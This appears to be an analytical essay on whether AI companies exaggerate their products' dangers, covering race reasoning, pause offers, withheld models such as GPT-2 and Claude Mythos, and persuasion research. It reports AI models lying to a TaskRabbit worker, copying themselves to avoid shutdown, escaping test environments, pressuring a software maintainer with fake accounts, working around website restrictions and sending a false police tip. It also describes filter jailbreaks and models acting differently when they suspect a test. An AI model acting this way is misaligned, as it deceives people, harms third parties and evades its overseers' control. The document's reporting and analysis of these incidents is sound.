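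Even a company that starts out careful may not stay that way. Matuschak points out that its founders, funders and employees all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that anyone who promises to resist them owes the public an explanation of how. Lockwood quotes Amodei's admission that the race will make it "increasingly hard to focus" on the danger of AI acting on its own. Amodei proposes to solve this with legislation that would bind Anthropic along with everyone else.

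The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, thinks the belief in a race is corrupting, because people who suppose that humanity's fate depends on winning will care less about the damage they do. His example is the Hugging Face break-in, which he blames on OpenAI's desperation to do well on a hacking test. One of his readers objected that Meta's models and the Chinese model Kimi K3 had also escaped their test environments, so the peculiar ideology of two companies can't fully explain such incidents.

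Jacob Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he considered it more cautious, The Times of Israel reports, but within the year he had concluded that "neither company is acting responsibly". Both judgments could be right. The "someone worse" argument only requires Anthropic to be better than the developer that would take its place, and if that developer is reckless, Anthropic could be better and still act irresponsibly.

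### A worked example

Suppose a careful company is deciding whether to try to build powerful AI. If it doesn't, its rivals will certainly build it, with a 20% risk of catastrophe. If it does, it has a 50% chance of building it first, which would lower the risk to 10%. Trying therefore reduces the overall risk from 20% to 15%, the average of the two outcomes.

Now suppose joining also shortens the race by two years, and each lost year of safety research adds two percentage points to the risk. The total risk is then 19%, and joining is barely worthwhile. If each lost year adds three points, the total is 21%, and the company should stay out.

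| Assumptions | Risk if it stays out | Risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| Joining costs no time | 20% | 15% |
| Two years lost, at 2 points a year | 20% | 19% |
| Two years lost, at 3 points a year | 20% | 21% |
| Two years lost, at 3 points a year, but rivals copy its methods and become 3 points safer | 20% | 19.5% |
| Two years lost, at 2 points a year, and competition halves its safety advantage | 20% | 21.5% |
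| Two years lost, at 2 points a year, and a 10% chance that nobody else would have built it | 18% | 19% |

These numbers are invented, and they leave out the benefits of AI, which matter a great deal to Amodei, but they show that small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. Leaving aside any influence on rivals, joining helps only if the chance of leading, multiplied by the safety advantage of a careful leader, is greater than the number of years lost multiplied by the risk each lost year adds. Here the two sides are equal when each lost year adds 2.5 percentage points of risk. The last row should worry anyone who casually says AI is "coming regardless", because with a total risk of 19% from joining, the company has to be more than 95% sure that others would build the technology without it.

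Most of these cases depend on how much a year is worth. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. By the same reasoning, losing such a year could greatly increase that risk. He would answer that time mattered less in 2023, when safety researchers had little to learn from the models. On this view, Anthropic could speed up AI development early with little harm, then use its position to slow it down when it mattered.

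That strategy is coherent, but its main drawbacks come now. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. The same month, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. At 2.5 points a year, a six-week delay amounts to about 0.3 of a point, and only if it holds back the whole frontier, not just Anthropic.

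Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had stayed out of AI development, so neither the company nor its critics can prove whether it has raised or lowered the total risk. The burden of proof should fall on the company, because other people could die if it is wrong.

### Stop building or stop warning

Newport rejects such calculations. In *Dear AI Companies* (June 2026), he imagined Ford publishing a slick report warning that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that nothing could be done while "less cautious" carmakers existed. He calls such publicity "doom trolling". He argues that if the companies believe their products could cause widespread harm, they must stop at once and use all their resources to stop everyone else. If they don't believe it, he says, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He wants them to stop posing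 as "reluctant stewards of an inevitable technology" and behave like normal consumer companies, which explain what their products are good for and justify the costs.

The Ford comparison leaves out the most important part of the companies' argument. Ford can end the fires in its trucks by no longer making them, but if Anthropic stops making Claude and Amodei is right about the danger, the public still has to live with everyone else's AI. Newport is more persuasive when he says that a company that believes its own warnings should work hard to stop its rivals. Even if a company is right to build AI, it has little excuse for putting all its effort into building faster.

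Newport's alternative, that the companies stop warning, is a bad one if the danger is real. A reader of his blog pointed out that fossil fuel companies in the 1970s knew their business posed grave risks and went to great lengths to conceal this. Newport can recommend reassurance because he is confident that nobody knows how to make superintelligent machines and that the labs are many key innovations away from doing so. Someone less confident has no reason to want the labs to be quieter.

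### An offer with a condition

*When AI builds itself*, the Anthropic report that provoked Newport, disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. In it, Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that AI designing its own successors was not inevitable, but could happen sooner than most institutions were prepared for. They thought it would be good for the world "to have the option to slow or ..." frontier development, and they expected Anthropic to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

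That condition is demanding because well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check on one another. Favaro and Clark note that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a lab that cheats could take the lead. Somebody would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Antitrust law makes some forms of coordination risky even between American companies. The companies also did not agree on who should decide. *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI had argued a day earlier that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single lab should determine the pace.

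The timing made some people suspicious. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) cited reports that, days before the call, Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Investors had little to fear from the offer to pause, since they could see how unlikely its condition was to be met.

One company might prefer a general pause, while another wants to win and is sure that nobody will pause. Both can offer to pause if their rivals do, and neither has to give anything up until the rivals agree. An observer can therefore learn almost nothing from the offer about which kind of company is making it. Anthropic's refusal to pause unilaterally is just as ambiguous. Favaro and Clark say that a lone pause would mainly change who the front-runner is. That is a good reason for a careful leader to keep going, but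 an ambitious leader could also use it as an excuse.

The offer shows that Anthropic doesn't regard the pace of AI as wholly beyond human control. Critics could also quote it if the others ever agree and Anthropic hesitates, although "we expect that we would" is closer to a forecast than a promise. The offer would be better evidence if the company said in advance what would trigger a pause and spent heavily on making one possible. Anthropic has taken some steps of this kind. It has let outside evaluators in without waiting for its rivals, and Lotz reports that it will try waiting 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei also joined more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies in petitioning the US government to help pace automated AI development.

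Amodei has made another conditional offer, which doesn't depend on rivals. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". But Anthropic itself would make that judgment, and it would have an enormous amount of money at stake.

OpenAI made a similar promise much earlier, in its 2018 charter. It committed to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. The charter defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The charter left it to OpenAI to judge which projects qualified, and OpenAI has continued to compete with Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

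## Are the warnings exaggerated? Models withheld as too dangerous

When a company says that a particular model is too dangerous to release, the model already exists, so outsiders can usually find out within months how far the claim was true. Nobody can yet check a forecast of human extinction, which makes these cases the best available test of the premise that AI companies overstate the danger. The test is limited, because a company could be right about hacking and wrong about extinction, or the reverse.

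### GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but released only a much smaller version of it. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training, and had learned to predict the next word in a text by training on 8 million web pages. Given an opening line, it could continue for several paragraphs in a matching style. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people could use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages.

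OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was modest by later standards and did not mention extinction. OpenAI admitted that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water and produced reasonable text only about half the time, even on familiar topics. It called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It also expected that other researchers would be able to build a copy.

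Outsiders could read a technical paper and some samples OpenAI had picked, but they couldn't try the full model. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Many said the model was nothing special and OpenAI was withholding it to get media attention. The digital rights group EFF objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered misuse before releasing their models.

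OpenAI then released the model in stages: a medium-sized version in May, one about half the full size in August and the full model in November. Between releases, it asked outside researchers to study the risks. Researchers at Cornell found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*, though a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. A center at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. The model could therefore be misused, but when OpenAI released the full version, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that anyone had done it.

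By August, withholding GPT-2 was achieving very little, since OpenAI had already spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it. Vanya Cohen, who built an open copy, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that secrecy did more to slow research on detecting fake text than to stop people from copying the model. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

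GPT-2 has been the standard example of a false alarm ever since. Kherroubi Garcia quotes its announcement next to one that Anthropic made in 2026, and treats both as part of the same fear-based marketing strategy. The example is weaker than it looks, because during the nine months in which OpenAI found no misuse, the public had only the smaller versions and other people's copies. GPT-2 was too weak to do much damage, but OpenAI was right about where the technology was heading, and people still worry about machine-written deception. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who thinks people overestimate what AI can do, lists fake information as one of her two big concerns about it.

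### The worker who solved a captcha

Most of the *Quanta* essay is about a different kind of exaggeration, in which the storyteller describes real events but leaves out what people did to cause them.

In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told a television audience what happened when testers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. GPT-4 couldn't solve it, so it went to TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, and messaged a worker for help. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 replied that it wasn't and that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle. One of the show's hosts called the story terrifying.

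According to the transcripts, the researchers had told GPT-4 to hire a human and use the name Mary Brown. They had also told it that it had a TaskRabbit account and given it a credit card. They dealt with the worker on its behalf, and when it lost track of the task halfway through, they reminded it that the worker could solve captchas. Harari's version closely follows the system card, the safety document that OpenAI published with the model. The card left out the prompts and the researchers' help. Quanta Magazine suggests that companies are happy to make their products sound scary because it is "the best advertising money can't buy".

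But nobody told GPT-4 to claim that it had bad eyesight. The essay explains this as the most statistically likely excuse for someone who can't solve a captcha. That is probably correct, but the excuse still fooled the worker. The test is good evidence that a model in 2023 would lie to complete a task, but not that it would think of hiring someone by itself. In April 2026, *Quanta* corrected its own skeptical account of how the humans had guided the model.

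The essay does the same with a story Geoffrey Hinton told a London audience in 2025, that a chatbot facing replacement had copied itself to another server because it "really doesn't want to be shut down". In the transcripts, the researchers had ordered the chatbot to achieve its goal at all cost and planted a company email explaining how it might copy itself. The essay concludes from such cases that there is no reason to fear AIs tricking people to avoid shutdown unless people tell them to. That may be right about shutdown, but the Hugging Face break-in three months later showed that it doesn't hold for unwanted behavior in general.

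### What Anthropic claimed about Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic said it did not plan to make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. OpenAI had done the same with GPT-2, and Anthropic co-founders Amodei and Jack Clark were among the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement.

The danger this time was hacking. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a method of using it. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Mythos had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

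Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan to fix the software flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. It also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

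Anthropic published far more evidence than OpenAI had in 2019. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers put each program in a sealed-off container, asked the model to find a vulnerability and let it read and run the code. A second copy of the model then judged whether the report was real and interesting. In one comparison, models had to write exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181 working exploits.

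One of the flaws they could describe in full was in FFmpeg, which many websites and apps use to play video. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. The number 65,535 means that the block belongs to no slice. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, but an attacker could build a frame with 65,536 of them, numbered from zero, so that the last slice would have the number 65,535. FFmpeg would then treat an empty position as part of the picture and write data where it shouldn't. The flaw was 16 years old, and automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Finding it was impressive, but the flaw wasn't very dangerous, because turning it into a working attack would have been difficult.

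The public had to take most of the other findings on trust. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so describing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". For various findings, they published a hash, which is a short code computed from a document. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed since April. This prevents the company from inventing a discovery afterwards, but until the release it doesn't show that the discovery is any good.

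Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had not given false-positive rates, which measure how often a tool reports a flaw that isn't there. The objection was fair, because a tool that makes 10,000 reports is remarkable if 1,000 are wrong, but mostly wastes the time of the people checking them if 9,000 are. Anthropic had reported no false positives among the FFmpeg crashes, which are easy to confirm automatically. Its contractors had also reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Neither figure was an error rate for the thousands of findings in the headline claim.

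### What outsiders found

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model that month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the institute's main test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected target. Mythos also failed a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version the institute tested in May finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts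 and the industrial one in 3 of 10.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the most careful outside assessment, separates the two skills that Anthropic had claimed together. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of writing exploits, and found that Mythos was around seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some skeptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos and had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI explained that some of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos, and others used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

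It was much less clear that Mythos was a big advance in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organizations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million worth of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Curl, a widely used and heavily checked tool for transferring data, was a useful test because its maintainers had already used other AI scanners. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities in curl. Three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real but low-severity vulnerability. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos did better than the earlier tools.

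In late May Anthropic published the kind of figure that Khlaaf had asked for. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that Mythos had rated high or critical in severity. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved the rating. At the same rate, about 3,900 of all 6,202 such findings would deserve it. More than a third of the ratings would then be too high, but the number of serious flaws would still be very large.

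In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), working for the security company VulnCheck, reviewed Anthropic's public records after almost five months. Where he could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws high or critical, while the software's maintainers had given only 51.3% those ratings. Anthropic had listed 2,736 of 26,153 findings in its disclosure ledger. Developers had fixed 202 of these, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245. Garrity also found that Anthropic's totals were inconsistent.

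Anthropic was by then claiming that 91.4% of the checked findings were real, and Garrity thinks the withdrawals cast doubt on that. But withdrawn findings are only about 9% of the ledger, which is roughly what one would expect if the claim were true. Withdrawing a report also takes less work than repairing software, so one would expect the withdrawals to come first. The withdrawn share could still rise as maintainers work through the 2,096 open reports.

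In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and says it is untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. He is also suspicious of the data, which Anthropic wouldn't release in detail. The curl result supports him on finding flaws. But he doesn't address the ability to write exploits, which an attacker needs to turn a flaw into a break-in, and the evidence for a large advance there is strong.

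### Nine weeks later

OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full. Anthropic put a model as strong as Mythos on sale in nine weeks.

In late May, Anthropic wrote that nobody, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for such a model. On June 2, it added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing and wrote that it had "yet to develop" the necessary safeguards (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) recalled that the company had at first considered the original Mythos too dangerous to release.

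Fable 5 came with filters, which are separate AI systems that watch for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. The same model without the hacking filters, called Mythos 5, went only to Glasswing partners. Anthropic said that outsiders had tried for more than 1,000 hours and failed to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the filters for a wide range of dangerous requests. The UK institute had made some progress towards one in a short test.

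The release doesn't prove that the April warning was false, because Anthropic had always said it hoped to release such models once its safeguards were good enough. But on June 2 it wrote that it had yet to develop those safeguards, and it is hard to believe that it built them by June 9. They must have been nearly finished already, so the public got a gloomier picture than the company had.

The US government took the danger more seriously than Anthropic did. On June 12 it barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one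 case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the findings were minor and that other public models could do the same.

Critics accuse Anthropic of exaggerating its models' powers, and now the company was complaining that the government had exaggerated them. This complaint is consistent with its April warning, which was about a model without filters, but each position suited Anthropic at the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) makes the checkable claim that every model the company had tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. The government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. By October, qualified security professionals could apply for three levels of access to the stronger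 models.

On June 2, Anthropic also predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. If they do and attacks don't increase, the April warning will look exaggerated, unless the patching prevented an increase.

### Accidents on real websites

The GPT-2 and Mythos announcements were about what people might do with a model. In autumn 2026, two organizations reported harmful things that models had done during tests.

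The UK institute had its own accident during a July test with internet access on and the hacking filters off. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When its researchers replayed the situation and told the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, it attacked just as often, although it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell whether they were better behaved or more suspicious.

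This is better evidence than a company's warning about its own product, because the institute sells no AI and the story embarrassed it as well as Anthropic. People had switched off the safeguards, but nobody had told the model to attack a stranger, so the usual correction to the captcha story only partly applies.

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported that the police were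 angry the company had taken two months to detect the tip and tell them.

Exaggeration does not explain this disclosure well. Anthropic played the incidents down, and a victim thought the company had been too slow to treat one of them as serious. Haiku is also one of the company's smaller models, and a false tip that ended up in a spam folder does not make it look powerful.

### Broken codes that nobody can name

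On December 2, 2026, three US government bodies announced that American AI companies had discovered something affecting cryptography in current use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the discoveries were theirs (Anthropic, 2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm and published no method. They said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which cover newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

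The government was less consistent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint announcement the same day, the NSA and the two other bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if the weakness is serious but hard to exploit, though outsiders can't tell whether it is. By the weekend, according to the headline of Caputo, Pantazi and Kay's *The world is not ending* (2026), officials and AI labs were working together to quell the fears. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse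 was imminent.

Britain's cybersecurity agency provided the best outside confirmation. After a US briefing, it said that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, *The Record* reported. It saw no immediate threat. This is weaker evidence than published mathematics, because the agency learned of the discovery from an ally and the public has to trust both governments. But neither government was selling a model, and the two companies are rivals that found the weaknesses separately, so an outright invention is very unlikely. We still don't know how serious the weaknesses are.

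### Premature, overstated, unverifiable or correct

A warning can go wrong in several ways that call for different responses, but people either call all of these cases hype or deny that any of them are.

The GPT-2 warning was premature. When a danger hasn't arrived yet, it makes sense to lift the restrictions, as OpenAI did, and test the next model just as carefully, because later models may still be dangerous. Anyone who dismissed the warning about Mythos because of GPT-2 was wrong about the exploits.

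Claude's severity ratings were overstated, and so were the popular versions of the captcha story. But if maintainers think that about half of the flaws are serious, rather than nine in ten, that half still needs fixing. Companies could prevent much of the exaggeration in stories like the captcha one by publishing the full prompts and a record of any human help with every alarming anecdote.

Outsiders cannot verify the cryptography warning for now, just as they could not verify most of the Mythos findings in April. The company's word alone is not enough reason to believe or dismiss such a warning. It matters more whether somebody with no stake in the company has seen the evidence, and whether there is a date by which everyone else can see it. Anthropic set itself a deadline to disclose the Mythos findings within 135 days of telling the software's developers, but the two companies have set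 no deadline for the cryptography findings. In the meantime, people can take precautions that make sense even if the warning is exaggerated, such as switching to the post-quantum standards, which quantum computers are a reason to do anyway.

Anthropic was correct that AI had become much better at writing exploits. Anyone running vulnerable software needs the patches, but after nearly five months Garrity could find only 202 completed fixes.

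## How a warning about one's own product persuades

To work as a sales pitch, an AI company's warning has to leave people thinking better of the product or the company. They might infer that a dangerous machine must be powerful, or that a company that admits the danger must be honest. Psychologists and marketing researchers have tested most of the ways this could happen, but only one of their studies involved AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested headlines about AI on 10,800 people to find out whether talk of extinction distracts the public from the technology's immediate harms. It did not test whether such talk helps sell chatbots.

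### Danger as proof of power

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Elon Musk tweeted, "ChatGPT is scary good. We are not far from dangerously strong AI." A reader who accepts the warning also accepts the compliment, because a chatbot that doesn't work could not overpower anyone.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists ways companies gain from talk of extinction, including that it makes their technology look sophisticated, makes their jobs sound important, and encourages people to invest in something that will supposedly be extremely powerful. The paper collects these claims from other critics and does not test them.

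In a 1992 advertising study, Cornelia Pechmann compared ordinary advertisements with ones that admitted a drawback. Admitting that an ice cream was high in calories made people think better of it, because they assume that fattening ice cream is creamy. Admitting a drawback unrelated to the selling point did not have this effect. AI's dangers are closely related to its selling points. For example, a bank's security team would pay for the same skill that lets Claude Mythos write exploits.

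Even a warning about fatal diseases can help sell a product. Yael Steinhart, Ziv Carmon and Yaacov Trope reported in 2013 that adding a health warning to a cigarette advertisement led smokers to buy fewer cigarettes when they expected delivery the next day, but more when delivery was months away. They argued that distance makes people think less about the side effects and more about how trustworthy the advertisement seemed. Warnings of extinction from AI usually concern a future model, so the danger they describe is also distant from the customer.

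However, a business choosing software has different concerns from a person choosing ice cream. An office manager who wants an AI agent to handle invoices has good reason to avoid one that might attack strangers. A product can also be dangerous because it works poorly, like the small Claude model that sent the Philadelphia police a false tip.

The best evidence about AI itself is a side result from Hoes and Gilardi. In their first study, people who read headlines about existential risk rated AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale. A later study found nearly the same effect. This confirms that such headlines make AI look more destructive, but it doesn't follow that readers also thought AI would be better at routine work such as invoicing.

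*Ask Me Anything!* (2026), a preprint by Jascha Bareis, makes the broadest case that fear and admiration work together. Bareis, who studies technology and society in Karlsruhe, read the companies' chatbot websites, the public statements of well-known technology figures and 86 *New York Times* articles. He argues that the hype around ChatGPT alternated between redemption, in which chatbots would solve every tedious problem, and doom, in which they would destroy jobs or humanity. Both stories presented chatbots as the force that would decide the future, and both kept people reading. He borrows the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems "that it would be nice to have".

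Bareis calls the doomsday story psychologically "very effective", but he interpreted texts and did not measure how people reacted to them. He also found that journalists helped the companies by using the metaphor of a race or battle more than the chief executives did. Google's Sundar Pichai told the *Times* that the word "race" sometimes concerned him. Bristow and colleagues add that media companies have their own reasons to repeat alarming claims, because drama attracts readers and people tend to think pessimists are clever.

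### Speaking against one's own interest

In 1966 the psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave students an interview with either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded almost nobody when he argued for more lenient courts, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stricter ones. Social psychology textbooks, including one from Macmillan, now teach that people generally trust a speaker more if he seems to argue against his own interest. A chief executive who says that his industry might kill everyone also seems to be arguing against his own interest, so people may trust him more for saying it.

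Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken tested an explanation in a 1978 study that also did not involve AI. Participants read about a town whose biggest company was polluting a river, then read a speech by a lawyer running for mayor who wanted the company to clean up despite the financial risk. In some versions he had worked for environmental interests, in others for industry. His audience consisted either of company workers or of environmentalists and people who lived off tourism.

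Wood's master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), summarizes the results. People thought the lawyer with an environmental past was sincere but biased about the facts. When he told environmentalists what they wanted to hear, people doubted that he meant it. In both cases he was less persuasive than a lawyer whose past or audience gave him reason to argue the other side.

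Among critics of the AI companies, Ball thinks the technologists have come to believe their own myth, while Burry thinks a company about to sell shares needs hype. Someone who agrees with either has a reason to discount what Amodei says about extinction without having to decide whether he is sincere.

The effect depends on the audience seeing no other reason for the speech. If the students had learned that stricter courts would lock up the criminal's competitors, his argument would have lost most of its force. The same should happen to a company's warning once people notice what the company gains from it.

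Suppose again that a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. If she believes that warnings are terrible for business, she might expect a company to warn about a real danger 90% of the time and an imaginary one only 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 9, and a warning raises her estimate to 50%. If she then realizes that warnings also attract investors, the ratio might fall to 1.5, and the same warning would raise her estimate only to 14%.

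This is a problem for the accusation, because every article that explains how warnings serve the companies makes the warnings less persuasive, at least as testimony against interest. If the critics convinced everyone, this part of their third premise would become false.

The research is also more mixed than the textbook rule suggests, because an audience can evidently decide that a speaker is unbiased without changing its mind very much. Wood ran a follow-up with 288 women studying psychology, who read an interview with a student called Jim H. about restricting pornography on campus. They judged him less biased when he went against his known views on free speech. But the effect on their own opinions was only marginally significant, and the thesis is inconsistent about its direction. In the results section, the students' opinions moved more when Jim argued as expected, while in the discussion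 they moved less.

The students also remembered fewer of Jim's arguments when his position was a surprise. Wood suspected that once they had decided he was unbiased, they saw less need to examine what he said. If the same is true of AI, a surprising warning from a company could make people examine its evidence less carefully. But an earlier experiment by Eagly and Chaiken found the opposite. Its topics were venereal disease and the job market for graduates, which mattered more to students than Jim's opinions did. Extinction ought to matter to people at least as much as the job market, though many may find it too remote to think about carefully.

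### Admitting the fault first

A general warning about AI applies to every company, so it doesn't much harm the one that gives it. A company speaks against its interest much more clearly when it discloses something its own model did. Anthropic did this in October 2026, when it reported Claude's unwanted actions on real websites. But such disclosures can also be good tactics.

Trial lawyers call the tactic "stealing thunder". A defense attorney brings up the worst evidence against the client before the prosecutor can, as the psychologist Kipling Williams explained in Purdue News' *Prof explains courtroom persuasion strategies, trial tactics* (2005). Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested the tactic in 1993 with students acting as jurors. Damaging evidence hurt a side less if that side raised it first, apparently because the jurors found that side more credible.

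Companies can also gain trust by disclosing their own bad news. *Softening the blow* (2014) used experiments to compare bad news that a company disclosed itself with the same news from somebody else. Companies with poor reputations suffered considerably less when they disclosed it themselves, because people found them more trustworthy. For companies with good reputations, it made no difference who disclosed it. None of these were AI companies, but the result suggests that a developer already known for its caution has the least to gain from disclosing bad news about itself.

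An audience that recognizes the tactic may not be persuaded by it. According to *Weathering the crisis* (2016), stealing thunder worked for an organization when people weren't explicitly aware that its message was meant to persuade them. In a 2003 courtroom experiment by Lara Dolnik, Trevor Case and Williams, the effect disappeared when the opposing lawyer pointed out the tactic to the jurors. Critics do the same when they call a company's disclosures a publicity stunt.

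All these experiments compare a confession with exposure by someone else, so they apply best to news that would have come out anyway. OpenAI had little reason to expect its models' break-in at Hugging Face to stay secret, since the victim was another AI company. But the false tip to the Philadelphia police was in a spam folder, and it might well have stayed unknown if Anthropic had said nothing. Stealing thunder is therefore a better explanation of OpenAI's disclosure than of Anthropic's.

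Research on two-sided messages, which include points against the speaker's case as well as for it, gives critics more support. In a 1999 review of many experiments, Daniel O'Keefe found that advertisements that admitted a drawback without answering it made the advertiser more credible but were, on average, no better at selling the product. Outside advertising, messages that raised an objection and answered it were more persuasive than messages that ignored it, while messages that raised an objection without answering it were less persuasive. A company that only admits to building something dangerous should therefore expect to gain credibility but not sales. It should expect to be more persuasive if it also offers an answer to the danger.

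### A threat with a remedy

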